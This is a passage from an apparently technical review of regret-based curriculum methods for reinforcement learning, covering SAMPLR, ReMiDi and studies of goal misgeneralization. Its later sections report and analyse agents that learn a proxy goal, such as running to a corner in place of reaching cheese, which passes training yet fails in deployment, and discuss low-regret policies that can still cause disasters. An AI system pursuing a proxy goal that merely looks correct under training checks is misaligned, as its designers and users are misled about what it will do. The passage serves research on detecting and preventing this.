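The bound for ordinary regret also included V\*, the regret that no policy can avoid in the worst case. That term disappears here because β has a gap of zero on every level. Hidden ice therefore no longer makes a small margin impossible, which is the main advantage of grounding the comparison.

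The average and robust criteria coincide at ε = 0, as they did for visible levels, if the number of possible histories is finite. A policy with the best average return must act optimally after every history it can produce, including those from rare levels. An exact optimizer would therefore not need an adversary. The adversary directs limited training to the rare histories on which an approximate optimizer would otherwise fail.

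The result still depends on where the histories stop. Suppose they can stop at any of 100 steps with equal probability, and the agent loses 0.60 through a mistake at step 5. The mistake counts only in histories that stop before it, about 5% of the total, so the gap on that level is only about 0.03. Applying the margin separately at each step would fix this.

### Results on the Formula 1 tracks

Jiang and colleagues compared SAMPLR with domain randomization, Robust PLR, and Robust PLR with naive grounding. They trained ten agents with each method and tested them, without further training, on copies of the Formula 1 circuits. The ice rate followed the true prior in one condition and was fixed at 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% in the others. The table gives mean returns and standard errors over the ten runs.

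| Ice rate in the test | Domain randomization | Robust PLR | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True prior | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
| 20% | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
| 40% | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
| 60% | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |
| 80% | −131 ± 11 | −151 ± 6 | −139 ± 9 | −111 ± 7 |

Under the true prior, SAMPLR and naive grounding performed almost equally well, so SAMPLR's extra practice on ice did not noticeably worsen its performance in normal conditions. At 40% ice, SAMPLR scored 120 points more than naive grounding. This comparison is the most informative because the two methods differ mainly in whether the adversary can choose the ice.

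A developer who compared the two agents by their average return over the prior would not notice this advantage. Even if SAMPLR gained 120 points on every track with more than 40% ice, its average return would rise by less than 0.06 because those tracks are so rare.

Although SAMPLR did better, its return at 60% ice was only about zero, so the points from the tiles it reached barely covered the penalties. At 80% ice, every method did badly.

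Jiang and colleagues report that SAMPLR's improvement was statistically significant at p < 0.001 for ice rates of 40% and 60%, and at p < 0.05 for 80%. They don't name the test they used in this experiment, and the figures in the table don't support such strong claims against every baseline. Recalculating from the published means and errors with a Welch t-test, which doesn't assume equal variances, gives p ≈ 0.04 against domain randomization at 40% ice, 0.02 at 60% and 0.14 at 80%, and values between 0.01 and 0.03 against naive grounding at all three rates. These values aren't corrected for multiple comparisons. A test that treated each circuit or episode as a separate observation could give much smaller values, but ten runs provide only ten independently trained agents. The results are reasonable but not overwhelming evidence that SAMPLR helps on icy tracks.

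Robust PLR did worst in every condition. Jiang and colleagues introduce the driving problem with an agent that sees too much ice and becomes too cautious, but in the experiment Robust PLR's agents met less ice than those trained with domain randomization. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the adversary favoured clear tracks because more points are available there, so regret tends to be higher. This suggests that its agents were too confident. SAMPLR's agents did meet more ice than the others, as its designers had hoped, but Jiang and colleagues don't explain why using fictitious transitions reversed the adversary's preference.

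Some details of the set-up also affect how far the results can be trusted. The researchers tuned the learning algorithm's settings partly on the Italian, Singaporean and German circuits with 20% ice, which were also part of the test. They chose the shared settings by how well domain randomization performed, so if this choice favoured any method, it was probably domain randomization. SAMPLR took 42 hours per run, compared with 24 for the other methods on the same hardware, because it had to run two simulators.

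The results test the theory only indirectly, because they measure average returns at chosen ice rates, not the shortfall in grounded utility on each level. Measuring that shortfall would require the best grounded utility achievable after each history, which nobody knows for this task. The Formula 1 test circuits also lie outside the set of levels that Theorem 1 covers. The training generator makes each track from at most 12 control points and, as Jiang notes in his thesis, can't reproduce those circuits that way. Good performance on them is evidence of useful transfer to new tracks, which Theorem 1 doesn't guarantee.

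The experiment also depends on an exact posterior. The fictitious simulator has an exact record of which visited tiles were icy, and it uses the Beta(1, 15) distribution from which the ice rate was drawn. Jiang and colleagues chose this setup to separate the effect of fictitious transitions from errors in a learned model. A developer who had to learn both the model and the posterior might get a smaller benefit.

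The agent has much less information. Its network processes one image at a time and has no memory, so it can't count the icy tiles it has crossed. The image includes a dashboard with the agent's latest action and its return so far, which may offer a hint. But the theory assumes a policy can choose its action separately after each history, while this network has to act the same way after any two histories that end in the same image.

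That could let the curriculum's bias back in, because the fictitious simulator gives the right odds after each history but doesn't correct how often each history appears in training. Suppose half of the training drives have crossed 20 clear tiles and half have crossed 20 tiles of which ten were icy. The correct probabilities of ice on the next tile are 2.8% and 30.6%. An agent with a memory could learn both, but one that can't tell the drives apart would learn their average, 16.7%, which is far above the prior's 6.25%.

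SAMPLR's return of 616 under the true prior suggests that this did little harm here. An agent without a memory can hardly recognise an icy track and switch to a more careful style, so the gain on icy tracks probably came from a way of driving that copes with skids and, judging by that return, loses almost nothing on a clear road.

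## Guessing games among solvable mazes: when the regret bound says too little

Every icy track contained something the driver couldn't see. In other tasks, only some levels require a pure guess, and skill helps on the rest. Beukman and colleagues showed in 2024 that training against worst-case regret can then get stuck on the guessing levels. A policy can meet the equilibrium bound exactly and still fail on every level where skill would have helped.

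### A bound that permits failure in every maze

The example combines the two identical-looking T-mazes with ordinary mazes. In a T-maze, where the arms give rewards of 1 and −1, guessing has a regret of 1.0 and no policy can guarantee less. An ordinary maze gives a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 for failing, so its regret cannot exceed 0.9. The agent can immediately tell an ordinary maze from a T-maze, and a single policy could solve all the ordinary ones.

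Suppose an agent guesses in T-mazes and stands still in ordinary mazes, while the adversary presents each T-maze half the time. The agent can't gain by changing its policy, because every policy averages a return of 0 on that mixture and its behavior in ordinary mazes doesn't affect its score. The adversary can't gain by switching to an ordinary maze, because that would lower the regret from 1.0 to 0.9. The pair is therefore an exact Nash equilibrium. With ε and δ both zero, the bound V* + ε + δ is 1.0 on every level, and every policy meets it in the ordinary mazes.

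Another agent might guess in T-mazes and solve every ordinary maze. Its largest regret is also 1.0, so minimax regret ranks the two agents equally. Beukman and colleagues say that chance and initialization typically determine which kind of policy an algorithm reaches. They call the problem regret stagnation.

Whatever the agent does, its regret is at least 1.0 in one of the two T-mazes, so an ordinary maze never has the highest regret. An adversary that maximizes exact regret therefore never presents an ordinary maze, even at the start of training.

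Raising the reward in ordinary mazes would only partly help. If a solved maze paid 1.1, an agent that stood still would have a regret of 1.1 there, and the adversary would present ordinary mazes until the regret fell to 1.0. The agent would reach that point with a success rate of only 9%, or 50% if the reward were 2. The skill needed to meet the bound therefore depends on how the designers scaled the rewards for skill against the rewards for guessing.

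Suppose 10% of deployment levels are T-mazes, split equally between the two kinds, and 90% are ordinary mazes. The best achievable average return is 0.81, and the agent that stands still gets 0. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the irreducible regret gap to measure how large a loss the minimax guarantee allows. The gap is V* minus the lowest average regret any policy can reach under the deployment distribution, which here is 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9. A policy within ε of the minimax value can fall short of the best average return by up to ε plus this gap, so the guarantee allows the agent to lose the full 0.81.

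### Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret

The remedy that Beukman and colleagues propose is to keep the policy's behaviour wherever the adversary has already tested it, then play the game again on the levels that remain. They call the resulting rule Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, or BLP. It works in rounds:

1. Find an equilibrium of the ordinary minimax regret game.
2. List the levels that the adversary presents with positive probability, and freeze the policy's behaviour after every history it can produce on them.
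3. Play a new game in which the adversary can choose only unlisted levels and the agent can change its behaviour only after histories that aren't frozen.
4. Add the new adversary's levels to the list, freeze the behaviour on them too, and repeat until the list contains every level.

In the example, the first round fixes the agent's behavior in the T-mazes. The second adversary can choose only ordinary mazes, where an agent that stands still now has the highest regret in the game. The agent can improve in these mazes because no T-maze produces the same histories. At the second equilibrium, it solves every ordinary maze and still guesses in the T-mazes.

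Under the refinement theorem of Beukman and colleagues, the policy after each round is still a minimax regret policy, its regret on the levels listed before that round is unchanged, and its largest regret on the other levels is no higher than before.

A policy's regret on a level depends only on what it does after the histories it can produce there. The agent can't change that behaviour on a listed level, so its regret there stays the same. On the unlisted levels, the agent could always keep its old policy, so an equilibrium of the new game can't increase its worst-case regret. Regret is therefore at most V* on every level, which makes the new policy minimax too. By induction, the same holds for every later round.

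The theorem limits the largest regret on the remaining levels, not the regret on each one. If two of them have regrets of 0.9 and 0.1, the next equilibrium may have a regret of 0.5 on both.

Freezing the behaviour chosen in one round can also lock in a poor choice. Standing still earns 0 in both T-mazes, so it has the same regret there as guessing. Suppose a third maze looks the same from the junction but gives a reward of 0.9 for the left arm and 0 otherwise. Guessing has a regret of 0.45 in this maze, and standing still has a regret of 0.90. If the first round happens to settle on standing still, later rounds can't switch to guessing, even though that would halve the regret in the third maze without increasing it in the other two.

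Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that the refined policy may not have the lowest possible worst-case regret on the remaining levels. They would like to move towards a leximin version of the rule, which would select guessing here because it breaks ties by the second-largest regret, then the third-largest, and so on.

Beukman and colleagues use a bet to rule out applying minimax regret afresh after every history. The agent is in one of two levels, A or B, and sees a signal that names the correct level 99% of the time. The agent must then bet $100 on which level it is in. If it follows the signal, it wins $98 on average on either level, $2 less than it would win if it knew the level.

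But an agent that applies minimax regret only after seeing the signal ignores the 99%. Both levels are still possible, so it hedges by tossing a coin. Its expected winnings are zero and its regret is $100 on both levels, fifty times as much. BLP avoids this because once a round has fixed the agent's behavior for a history, later rounds can't change it.

Averaging under a fixed prior avoids this conflict. If the two levels are equally likely, the posterior after the signal is 99%, and following the signal is the best choice both before and after the agent sees it.

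### Beliefs after an unexpected history

The "Bayesian" in BLP's name comes from perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a standard refinement of Nash equilibrium. A perfect Bayesian policy acts optimally after every history under some belief about the level, and that belief follows Bayes' rule wherever the history has positive probability.

The original equilibrium doesn't require this of the agent in an ordinary maze. The adversary gives ordinary mazes zero probability, so applying Bayes' rule when the agent sees one would mean dividing by zero. Any action is then compatible with equilibrium, including standing still.

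Beukman and colleagues prove that a BLP policy acts like some perfect Bayesian policy after every history it can produce. They take the first round in which the history could arise and use that round's adversary as the prior. If some other behaviour did better under the resulting posterior, the agent could have lowered its average regret by switching to it in that round, so the round would not have ended in equilibrium. Histories that the policy never produces on any level don't affect its regret, so they can replace its behaviour there with something sensible.

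These beliefs come from the adversaries and may have little to do with deployment. In the fruit task, a BLP policy would still choose the minimax mixture of apple and banana, which is optimal under the adversary's odds but not under the true ones.

### The ReMiDi algorithm

Beukman and colleagues turn the rule into an algorithm called ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions). In its ideal form, it trains a new policy and a new adversary in each round until they reach equilibrium. It discards any experience that levels from earlier rounds could also have produced. After each history, the final policy follows the behaviour learned in the first round where that history could occur.

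The implemented version is less exact. Each round runs Robust PLR with its own buffer for a fixed amount of training, because it is hard to tell when a game has reached equilibrium. To keep settled levels out of a new buffer, the algorithm repeats the agent's actions from the new level in every level of the earlier buffers and compares the observations. If the whole episode matches one of them, the algorithm rejects the new level. If only the beginning matches, it keeps the level but trains the agent only on the part that differs.

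The freezing is only approximate because all the rounds share one network. Training on new histories can still change what the network does after old ones. Beukman and colleagues suggest occasionally returning to the old buffers, though they did not do so in these experiments.

In the worst case, ReMiDi needs one round per level, which is infeasible for the mazes because there are more than 10⁴⁰ possible layouts. Beukman and colleagues used four rounds for the mazes and two for the lever and robot tasks. Each buffer holds 256 mazes, so checking one episode in the fourth round requires repeating its actions in up to 768 mazes from the three earlier buffers.

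The check also relies on deterministic environments. If a door opens after a random number of kicks, as in the fruit task, two runs on the same level can differ by chance. A developer would then have to treat the random seed as part of the level, or learn a model of how likely each history is on the earlier levels.

### Experiments with unavoidable guesses

In most of their experiments, Beukman and colleagues computed regret exactly, so poor estimates couldn't explain the results. The smallest test had six levels, each with a single choice between two actions. When every level had its own observation, ordinary minimax regret training reached zero regret on all six. They then made the levels look alike in pairs. In the table, the second action's payoff is always the opposite of the first's, and the last column follows from the payoffs.

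| Levels that look alike | Payoffs of the first action | Lowest worst-case regret for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −0.1 and 0.7 | 0.175 |
| 3 and 4 | −0.7 and 0.1 | 0.175 |
| 5 and 6 | −1.0 and 1.0 | 1.0 |

V* is 1.0 because of the third pair, so the bound allows almost six times as much regret as necessary on the other two. The ordinary adversary soon presented only levels 5 and 6, and the agent never reached the lowest regret on the other levels. ReMiDi reached the lowest regret on all three pairs.

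The maze experiment followed the original example, with T-mazes making up half of the randomly generated levels. Robust PLR trained almost exclusively on T-mazes, and its agents did poorly on a standard set of unseen ordinary mazes. ReMiDi used T-mazes in its first round, then rejected them because their histories were already in its first buffer. Its agents solved more of the test mazes than agents trained with Robust PLR or against a return-minimizing adversary.

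In a variant, the adversary could blindfold the agent by replacing its observations with zeros. Robust PLR trained almost entirely on blindfolded levels, yet its agents still solved many of the test mazes without the blindfold. ReMiDi's agents did better, but some skills carry over even from levels that the adversary chose for their unavoidable regret, so the bound permits failure but does not guarantee it.

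The lever game leaves less room for such transfer. The agent pulls one of 64 levers, only one of which is correct. When the observation identifies the correct lever, the reward is 1 for pulling it and −1 for pulling another. When the answer is hidden, the rewards are 10 and −10. A random guess then earns −9.69 on average, for a regret of 19.69, whereas regret is at most 2 when the answer is visible. Both algorithms found the hidden lever about one time in 64, which is the best possible rate. When the answer was visible, ReMiDi's agents always pulled the correct lever, but Robust PLR's agents failed to do so because they had hardly ever trained on that case.

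In the last experiment, simulated robots with four different bodies had to walk forward while the adversary distorted their actions. The adversary could instead choose levels that ended after one action. The reward in these levels was 10,000 if one component of the action had the right sign and −10,000 otherwise, and the robot couldn't observe which sign was right. The table gives the mean return for undisturbed walking, with the standard deviation over ten runs.

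| Robot body | Robust PLR | Return-minimizing adversary | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 ± 2 | −49 ± 4 | 257 ± 35 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 ± 14 | −16 ± 3 | 321 ± 16 |
| Hopper | 67 ± 19 | 86 ± 15 | 193 ± 2 |
| Walker | 126 ± 68 | 148 ± 67 | 344 ± 21 |

ReMiDi's advantage is large for every robot body, but the stakes on the guess are also large. A robot that doesn't walk misses out on a few hundred points, while a guess has an unavoidable regret of 10,000. If the guess had been worth ±10, the regret for not walking would have been larger, and the adversary would have kept presenting walking levels.

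Beukman and colleagues say that they designed these tasks to have irreducible regret, and that stagnation hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because a single policy could often do well on every level. The experiments convincingly show that the mechanism works as the theory predicts, but not how often a developer would encounter stagnation.

Another way to avoid guessing games might be to stop selecting levels by regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects them by learnability, defined as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's probability of solving the level. The score is zero for levels the agent always or never solves.

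By this measure, though, a T-maze would be the ideal training level. An agent that guesses succeeds half the time, so the T-maze scores 0.25, the highest possible, however long the agent trains. Ordinary mazes would score zero for an agent that stands still in them. Beukman and colleagues use "learnability" to mean the part of the regret that the agent could still remove. For the same agent, this is 0 in a T-maze and 0.9 in an ordinary maze. That quantity would direct training to the right levels, but computing it requires knowing how much of the regret is irreducible.

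### Whether grounding removes the problem

Robust ε-Bayes optimality judges a policy by its grounded shortfall, the amount it loses compared with the best policy that has the same history and knows the true prior. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Beukman and colleagues work out whether this criterion also lets an agent stand still in ordinary mazes. The answer here is an inference from the version of the definition that compares both policies from the same histories.

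Suppose the prior makes the two T-mazes equally likely. At the junction, each arm is correct with probability ½, so every choice has an expected return of 0 and guessing is already Bayes optimal.

| | Regret, T-maze | Grounded shortfall, T-maze | Regret, ordinary maze | Grounded shortfall, ordinary maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses, then stands still in ordinary mazes | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
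| Guesses, and solves ordinary mazes | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that sought the largest grounded shortfall would ignore the T-mazes and present ordinary mazes until the agent could solve them. The agent that stands still fails the criterion at any ε below 0.9. The criterion therefore avoids the defect of minimax regret without a second round.

The T-mazes return to the curriculum only if the agent can learn to do better on them than guessing. If the goal is in the left arm on 90% of T-mazes, turning left earns 0.80 on average and guessing earns 0, so the adversary has a reason to present T-mazes until the agent turns left. A BLP policy would go on guessing, because it doesn't use the prior. Guessing is better if the designers are wrong and the goal is in the right arm on 90% of T-mazes, since an agent that always turned left would then average −0.80.

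Theorem 1 as Jiang and colleagues print it doesn't guarantee this advantage because, as with the delivery robot's two sites, its adversary maximizes ordinary regret. Here the adversary would present only T-mazes, and an agent that guesses there could still fall 0.9 short in every ordinary maze.

Beukman and colleagues make the closely related objection that a regret-seeking adversary can break SAMPLR's assumption of shared support by putting all its weight on levels with irreducible regret. This objection is valid against the theorem as printed.

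It is much weaker against an adversary that seeks the grounded shortfall. If that adversary is within δ of its best reply, it can't gain more than δ by switching to a level it has left out. So the bound of ε + δ also covers levels that never appear in training, provided the adversary could have chosen them.

This defence assumes that the adversary measures the shortfall correctly, but SAMPLR's scores may not reflect it. Suppose SAMPLR scores levels as Robust PLR did in the fruit task, by how far outcomes exceed the value network's predictions. In a T-maze, a well-trained network predicts 0, and the agent gets 1 half the time and −1 otherwise. The lucky guesses alone give the maze an average score of 0.5. In an ordinary maze where the agent stands still, the predicted and actual returns are both 0, so the score is 0. SAMPLR could then keep selecting T-mazes even though their grounded shortfall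 is zero. Beukman and colleagues did not include SAMPLR in their comparisons, so their results don't show whether this happens in practice.

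## The mouse and the cheese: rare training levels and the wrong goal

A policy can also fail on rare levels when it can observe the whole environment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze and can see the full layout, including the cheese. The cheese is in the top-left corner of nearly every training maze, so a mouse that always runs to that corner gets almost as much reward as one that runs to the cheese. Someone watching the training could hardly tell which habit the mouse had learned, because the difference shows only when the cheese is elsewhere and the mouse runs to an empty corner.

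This failure is called goal misgeneralization. In a new situation, the agent keeps its skills but behaves as if it had a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) introduced the term. One of its examples is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

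The reward in CoinRun was correct, since the game rewarded the agent for getting the coin and never for reaching the end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes this problem, goal misgeneralization, from goal misspecification, in which a developer or user gives the system an imperfect stand-in for the goal they intend. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that making an agent's skills more reliable without correcting its goal could make matters worse, because the agent would apply those skills to the wrong goal.

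### Levels that separate two goals

The true goal is the rewarded one, reaching the cheese, and the proxy goal is reaching the corner. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. Mazes with the cheese in the corner are non-distinguishing because the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese. So are mazes with the cheese walled off, because every policy gets zero reward there.

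A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best return for the true goal. When the cheese is in the middle of the maze, a mouse that runs to the corner and waits there until time runs out earns 0, when it could have earned nearly 1. The definition requires only one such policy because an agent with the wrong goal may still do the right thing by luck.

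Abdel Sadek and colleagues then describe a shift in which distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment. All other levels are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

### A wrong goal that passes on average

Let returns lie between 0 and 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α is at most ε, some policy is ε-Bayes optimal in training, perfectly optimal for the proxy goal in deployment, and more than βC short of the best return for the true goal there. The proof constructs the policy:

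1. On every level, let the policy be optimal for the proxy goal. On distinguishing levels, pick a version that loses more than C on the true goal, which exists by definition.
2. On non-distinguishing levels its regret is 0, also by definition.
3. On distinguishing levels its regret is at most 1, so its average regret in training is at most α × 1 + (1 − α) × 0 = α ≤ ε.
4. In deployment, a share β of levels each cost it more than C, so its average regret there is more than βC.

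The result follows because the policy sees the level, so its average regret equals its shortfall from the best average. This applies the ε/p limit from the delivery robot example to a whole class of levels.

If the cheese lies outside the corner in 1% of training mazes, the corner-seeking mouse is ε-Bayes optimal at ε = 0.01, like the robot that always drove into the corridor. If the cheese is never in the corner after deployment, the mouse's return can drop to 0.

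The condition α ≤ ε is sufficient for a policy with the proxy goal to keep its average loss within ε, but it isn't necessary. If the policy loses only 0.1 on each distinguishing level, such levels could make up 10% of training and its average loss would still be 0.01. A policy that loses more than C on every distinguishing level can't stay within ε once αC exceeds ε. Designers who knew C and ε could use this to choose a safe share of distinguishing levels, but ε is especially hard to know for a neural network because it depends on how far training got.

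When α is 0, better optimization does not help. For this case, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a lemma that if two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation but diverge badly somewhere else, then some highly capable agent is exactly optimal in training but pursues the wrong goal elsewhere.

Both results concern what training could produce. Whether it tends to produce corner-seeking mice depends on the learning algorithm. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence that it does, at least for a while, in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. Farrugia-Roberts, who led the mouse study with Abdel Sadek, is a co-author. They trained an agent to find cheese that lay in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the grid in the rest. At first, the agent moved up and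 left with equal probability. Later it headed firmly for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could. It learned to go straight to the cheese only after that.

Regret fell sharply at each change, while the estimated complexity of the policy rose. The researchers' theory predicts that simple policies with high regret will be followed by complex policies with low regret. In their grid, most episodes gave the agent a reason to leave the corner-seeking stage. If only one episode in a thousand did, an agent could plausibly stay in that stage for the rest of training, though the researchers report no such run in these results.

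*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines how to predict, from an agent's training, what it will pursue in environments it hasn't seen. The study covers more than 100 training pipelines and tests each on more than 250 unfamiliar environments. Work of this kind could help developers predict which of the behaviors permitted by the theorem are likely.

### Why a small worst-case regret rules it out

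A regret-seeking adversary would immediately select mazes with the cheese away from the corner, because the corner-seeking mouse has a regret of nearly 1 there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy sees the level and its worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, then it is ε-optimal under every deployment distribution. The proof uses the same reasoning as for the robot with the working lamp. The minimum worst-case regret, V*, is 0 when levels are visible, so the policy's regret is at most ε on every level, and so is its average regret under any distribution over levels. If the adversary is only within δ of its best reply, the margin becomes ε + δ.

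The proof's main practical attraction is that it does not use the proxy goal, or α, β or C. Designers don't have to guess that the mouse might learn "go to the corner" rather than "go to the top row" or "follow the left wall", because every habit that falls more than ε short of optimal on some level fails the same test. The proof also does not distinguish a wrong goal from clumsiness.

Conversely, as with the robot, a policy that is ε-optimal under every distribution is within ε of minimax regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conclude that a designer who wants the full set of policies that withstand every shift should use minimax regret, or a refinement of it, as the objective. Other training methods might still produce one of those policies. A designer who is sure that the cheese will stay in the top half of the maze doesn't need a policy that withstands every shift.

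Robust ε-Bayes optimality requires the same thing of the mouse, because with visible levels it reduces to a regret of at most ε on each level in the support. The prior has to include mazes with the cheese outside the corner, but any positive probability is enough.

The theorem limits how much return a mouse can lose by pursuing a wrong goal, but it doesn't rule out the wrong goal. For example, a mouse might always visit the corner before going to the cheese. The experiments use a discount factor of 0.999, so cheese ten steps away is worth 0.99 to a mouse that goes straight there and 0.95 to one that arrives after 50 steps. The detour reduces the return by only 0.04, so a mouse that still has the corner as a goal counts as near-optimal at ε = 0.05. If a later version of the task penalizes delay more heavily, the same habit will lose more return.

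Regret is also limited as a measure of safety. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that comparing performance with the optimum doesn't show whether an outcome is merely suboptimal or catastrophic. They propose two other reference points. The baseline value is how good things would be if nobody deployed the agent, and performance below it is detrimental. The orthogonal value is what an outcome unrelated to human preferences would be worth, and it is usually far lower. A result is more catastrophic the further it falls from the baseline towards the orthogonal value.

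By this standard, the mouse in the empty corner is useless but harmless, since a maze with no mouse also earns 0. A policy with low expected regret, however, can still cause disasters. Suppose the best outcome is worth 1, leaving the agent switched off 0.95 and a disaster 0. A policy with an expected regret of 0.05 might earn 0.95 in every episode, the same as no agent, or it might earn 1 in 19 episodes out of 20 and cause a disaster in the other. The theorem treats these policies alike. A designer who wants to exclude the second would have to set ε well below 0.05 or give disasters a much lower reward.

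### If the mouse can't see the cheese

When the cheese is out of sight, V* is no longer 0 and the guarantee weakens, as it did in the T-mazes. The policy can then fall short of the best average return by up to ε plus the irreducible regret gap, which is V* minus the irreducible regret in deployment.

Suppose the cheese is in one of two closed rooms and the mouse has time to search only one. The minimax policy tosses a coin, with a regret of 0.5 wherever the cheese is. If the cheese is in the left room 90% of the time in deployment, the best policy always searches there, earns 0.9 on average and has an irreducible regret of 0.1. The gap between the two regrets is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, which is exactly how far the coin-tossing mouse falls short of the best policy. If the rooms were equally likely in deployment, the gap would be 0 and the original guarantee would hold again.

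Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement like that of Beukman and colleagues for large gaps. It wouldn't help with the two rooms, because the refined policy would still toss a coin there, just as it would still guess in the T-mazes.

Hiding the cheese also changes what counts as a mistake. A mouse that can't see the cheese and heads for the room where it usually lies is making a sensible guess, even when the guess is wrong. This behavior satisfies robust ε-Bayes optimality, but heading for the usual room when the cheese is visible in the other one does not. Ordinary worst-case regret is high in both cases.

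### Three grid worlds

To test the theory, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three tasks on a 13 × 13 grid. Each tile has a 25% chance of containing a wall, and an episode lasts at most 128 steps.

| Task | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Proxy goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | Reach the corner |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish on the same tile | Cheese and dish placed separately | Reach the dish |
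| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys for their own sake |

In Keys and Chests, each chest pays 1 and opening it uses up a key. When keys are scarce, an agent that grabs every key it sees does nearly the right thing. When keys are plentiful, it wastes time on keys it will never need. (The classes are approximate in all three tasks. Random placement occasionally walls off the cheese, for instance, which makes a supposedly distinguishing level useless for telling the goals apart.)

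The researchers varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1, and also tried 0 and 1. They compared domain randomization with Robust PLR and ACCEL, which replay and edit levels with high regret. To compute regret, the adversary needs the best possible return on each level. In one version it used the highest return the agent had achieved there, and in the other it used the exact value, which a program computed from the map. The program found the shortest path to the cheese, and for the keys and chests it tried 21,600 possible orders of collection.

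The researchers then measured each agent's average return on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator. Domain randomization needed α of about 10% to do well in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. With smaller shares, its agents pursued the proxy goal. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method still worked at 1%, and some worked at lower shares. ACCEL with exact best returns was robust in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. Robust PLR with estimated returns was the least robust of the regret-based methods overall.

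Domain randomization failed even when the agent saw thousands of mazes in which the cheese could be anywhere. Training on the cheese tasks took 200 million steps, in batches of 256 parallel environments running for 128 steps. If each environment got one new maze per batch, an agent saw about 1.56 million mazes. At α = 1%, roughly 15,600 of them came from the generator that places the cheese anywhere, and the agent still learned to run to the corner. At α = 0.001%, random sampling would have given ACCEL only about 16 such mazes, but it succeeded by making many edited copies of the few it found.

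Robust PLR and ACCEL run extra episodes to score levels, about two for every one used in training, so some of their advantage might come from the additional simulation. A longer experiment in Cheese on a Dish provides evidence against this. The researchers trained with domain randomization for 1,500 million steps, with three runs per setting. At α = 0.1%, it gradually stopped misgeneralizing, as one would expect if longer training lowers ε. But at smaller values of α, it still did worse than most regret-based methods did after 200 million steps.

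The researchers also scored each agent on the proxy goal, which they had never rewarded, because low returns alone wouldn't distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from one that was lost. The agents that failed to reach the cheese did reach the corner or the dish, and they did well on the usual training levels. In Keys and Chests, where the proxy goal is harder to define, the failing agents carried more keys. By contrast, training with an adversary that minimizes return impaired even the agents' ordinary skills. In Cheese in the Corner, this adversary filled about 80% of its buffer with unsolvable mazes for most values of α, and its agents did poorly on both kinds of level.

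The results also depended heavily on how the input represented the dish and the cheese. In the main experiments on Cheese on a Dish, six layers of the input marked the dish's position and only one marked the cheese's. With one layer each, all the methods, including domain randomization, were fairly robust even at small α. Adding layers for the dish made agents trained with domain randomization much more likely to chase it, but had little effect on the regret-based methods. So how rare is too rare depends on the setup. Langosco and colleagues found that a share of 2% was enough in CoinRun, which lies between the two thresholds for domain randomization here.

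None of these agents comes close to what the theorem describes. The test score is an average over distinguishing levels, but the theorem requires low regret on each one. The researchers also kept the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed and moved the cheese through 122 positions, testing one trained agent per setting. The more advanced methods succeeded in more positions, but some agents had blind spots, positions where they kept missing the cheese. A single blind spot with regret near 1 makes the worst-case regret near 1, even if the average is good. The results support the claim that selecting levels by regret makes goal misgeneralization rarer, but they don't show that training reached an approximate minimax policy.

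### When editing made things worse

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated returns did worse than domain randomization. It differed from the version that succeeded only in its estimate of the best return, so the estimate must be responsible.

An agent can open at most three chests on either kind of level, because the usual levels have three keys and the distinguishing ones have three chests. Suppose an agent usually opens one. On a usual level, which has ten chests, it may once have opened three by chance, so its estimated regret is 3 − 1 = 2. On a distinguishing level it may never have opened more than one, so the estimate is 1 − 1 = 0, although the true regret is also about 2. (These figures are illustrative and ignore the discount.) The adversary then tends to choose the usual levels, where the agent can learn least about the value of spare keys.

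Editing makes this bias worse. Robust PLR can only replay levels it has drawn, while ACCEL makes edited copies of high-scoring levels, which here were the wrong ones. Domain randomization at least presents distinguishing levels at their natural rate. The adversary's ability to amplify rare levels helped in the case of the mouse in the corner, but it helps only when the distinguishing levels score well.

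### Levels out of reach and rewards that are wrong

The theorem assumes the adversary can choose any level, but in practice it has to find the level first. At α = 0, Robust PLR never draws a distinguishing maze, so it has none to replay. ACCEL has the same problem if its edits leave the cheese where it is, as they did in the main experiments. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed an edit to move the cheese anywhere, ACCEL prevented misgeneralization even at α = 0.

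They also tried a final edit that placed the cheese at random with probability α and otherwise put it back in the corner. This version did worse than the one that never moved the cheese. It could create new distinguishing mazes, but when it edited one it had already found, the result was almost always an ordinary maze.

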